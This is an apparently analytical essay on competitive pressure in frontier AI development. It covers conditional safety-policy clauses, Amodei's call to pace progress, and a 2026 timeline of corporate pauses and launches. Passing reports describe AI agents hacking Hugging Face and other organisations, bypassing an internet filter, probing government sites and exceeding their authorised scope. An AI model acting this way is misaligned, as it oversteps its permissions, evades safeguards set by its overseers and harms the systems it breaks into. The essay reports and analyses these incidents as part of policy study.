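### Clauses for when rivals do not follow

Some safety policies allow a company to relax its own rules if its competitors are less careful. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it.

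Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic would no longer stop if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes reports every three to six months with its "determinations about whether to continue AI development and deployment" in light of the risks. Outside reviewers may examine these reports, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

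The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may change.

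OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a rival releases something dangerous and limits how far OpenAI may follow. Anthropic's newer condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race. If every developer adopted it, only a firm with a clear lead would stop, so no firm would stop in a close race, which is when the leader takes the fewest precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

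Both clauses are defensible. A firm that stops alone may lose its influence and achieve little, as Gan's figures suggest. But each company judges for itself whether the condition applies, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. A joint agreement could let an independent evaluator decide whether a rival had broken the rule, and could release the other firms only from the duty that the rival ignored.

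In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. This would remove the reason to race, but only if OpenAI admitted that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy.

### Amodei's essay and its reception

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators, common industry standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress. Embedded evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

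Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis supported the direction but said the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. None of these replies set a limit on how fast the firms would develop AI. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay supports the view that a firm can hold back alone, but one delay is weak evidence of what a firm would do in a close race.

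The table compares what companies gave up with what they launched or raised. It covers only public acts, and launches are much easier to see than unannounced delays.

| Date in 2026 | Costly restraint | Competitive moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to mid-August | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that falls short of stronger controls (7 August) | Cursor and SpaceX release a joint model (July). Meta releases Muse Glimmer with open weights (10 August). xAI releases Grok 4.6 (12 August). SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor (14 August) |
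| Late August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training (18 August) and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reports pausing some training and outside hacking tests for several weeks (31 August) | OpenAI gives notice that it will end Cursor's access to its models (28 August) |
| 1 to 11 September | OpenAI limits Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September). OpenAI starts to roll out Astra (3 September) |
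| 12 to 24 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators (12 September). Meta discloses its delay of Muse (15 September) | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| 25 to 30 September | OpenAI pauses training and other work on its most capable models (by 25 September). Press reports say it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October (28 September) | Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28 September). OpenAI reportedly seeks at least $30 billion at a value of about $1.4 trillion (29 September). Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access (30 September) |
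| October | | Anthropic launches Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI starts to roll out a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT (7 October). Google Cloud announces a workplace agent (8 October) |
| November and December | OpenAI names its embedded assessors (16 November) | NVIDIA announces Nemotron 4 Super (1 December). OpenAI agrees to supply its more advanced models to SpaceX's Grok Build (2 December) |

The early October dates come from International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, a weaker source than the company announcements and agency reports used for most other entries.

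### What explains the restraint

OpenAI chose to make its August pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning meant for deployment. OpenAI lost time on its next models but kept selling the existing ones, and it began rolling out Astra six days after resuming its largest run. The incident is enough to explain the pause, since any company would want to find out what had gone wrong.

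Anthropic also acted alone when it paused the outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, some of the riskier training. It described these pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Stopping the tests was an obvious response to those incidents. The training pause probably cost more, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after it announced the pauses.

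OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to an agent in training that got around an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so it accepted a delay of unknown length. By November METR was due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that such training had resumed or soon would.

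Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the most expensive decision in the table, because OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Few businesses would want an agent like that, so weak demand could explain the decision as well as concern for the public could. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from California over earlier incidents, and another incident would have strengthened the state's case.

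Meta also delayed Muse voluntarily. Zuckerberg cited safety and security, but without the test results nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model was dangerous, unfinished or both. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities cost OpenAI some sales, but they also protect it from liability and from the kind of government order that took Fable 5 off the market.

The promise to admit evaluators was the only restraint in the table that two rivals agreed to together, and it slowed neither of them much. Every pause in training was unilateral and followed an incident. These temporary pauses are some evidence against Tan's claim that smaller disasters won't deter anyone, but they are weak evidence that developers would accept a long delay because a rival had promised to do the same. There is no public sign that Anthropic or Google slowed down when OpenAI stopped training in late September.

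Financial pressure makes a longer delay harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, and they report that the company was preparing to list its shares. A company that has to pay for chips whether or not it releases a model loses more by waiting. Altman suggested that OpenAI might delay its own listing to focus on safety, according to International Business Times, but the reported fundraising still gives new investors a claim on its growth.

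### Developers outside the agreement

Even if the leading American firms kept a common pace, others might not. One objection is that Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models would catch up, take the firms' customers and release equally dangerous systems with fewer safeguards. On this view, the members would give up their lead without making anyone safer, and would abandon the agreement once they expected that outcome. Amodei accepts part of this argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

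How much firms outside an agreement can undermine it depends on the type of danger. A hacker whom C turns away can use an outsider's model instead, so the risk of misuse depends largely on the least careful developer with a capable model. Slowing the leaders reduces the risk of losing control of the most advanced system, even while others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on the most capable firm, so a leader that pauses lowers the danger until its rival overtakes it. One laboratory's restraint also lowers the risk in Gan's model, although it leaves out foreign rivals.

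A lead also lets the members pause for a while without falling behind outsiders. If they are nine months ahead and pause for six, they are still three months ahead when they resume, provided the outsiders keep their old pace. Outsiders may slow down if they rely on copying the leaders' methods. But a lead is hard to measure, and a pause that uses it up can't be repeated soon.

Governments could put firms that stay outside at a disadvantage. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes allowing companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and barring countries without a certified regulatory system from importing such chips. He thinks this is feasible because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and many steps in chip production depend on only one to three companies. He acknowledges that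 the case depends on computing power remaining essential, so training methods that need less of it would weaken the case, as would smuggling or a Chinese supply of comparable chips.

Open-weight developers are harder to deal with because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But open release may also weaken the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the common pace. In practice, developers publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A free model of nearly the same quality reduces the reward for coming first, but it also gives people a copy whose safeguards they can remove.

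Rivals with little trust in each other have sometimes accepted checks. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than training runs are to measure, but firms outside an agreement have their own reasons to fear a system they can't control. The leading firms could therefore start with a limited pause and shared incident reports, which are worth having even if other firms refuse to join. Longer delays could wait until governments can bring those firms in.
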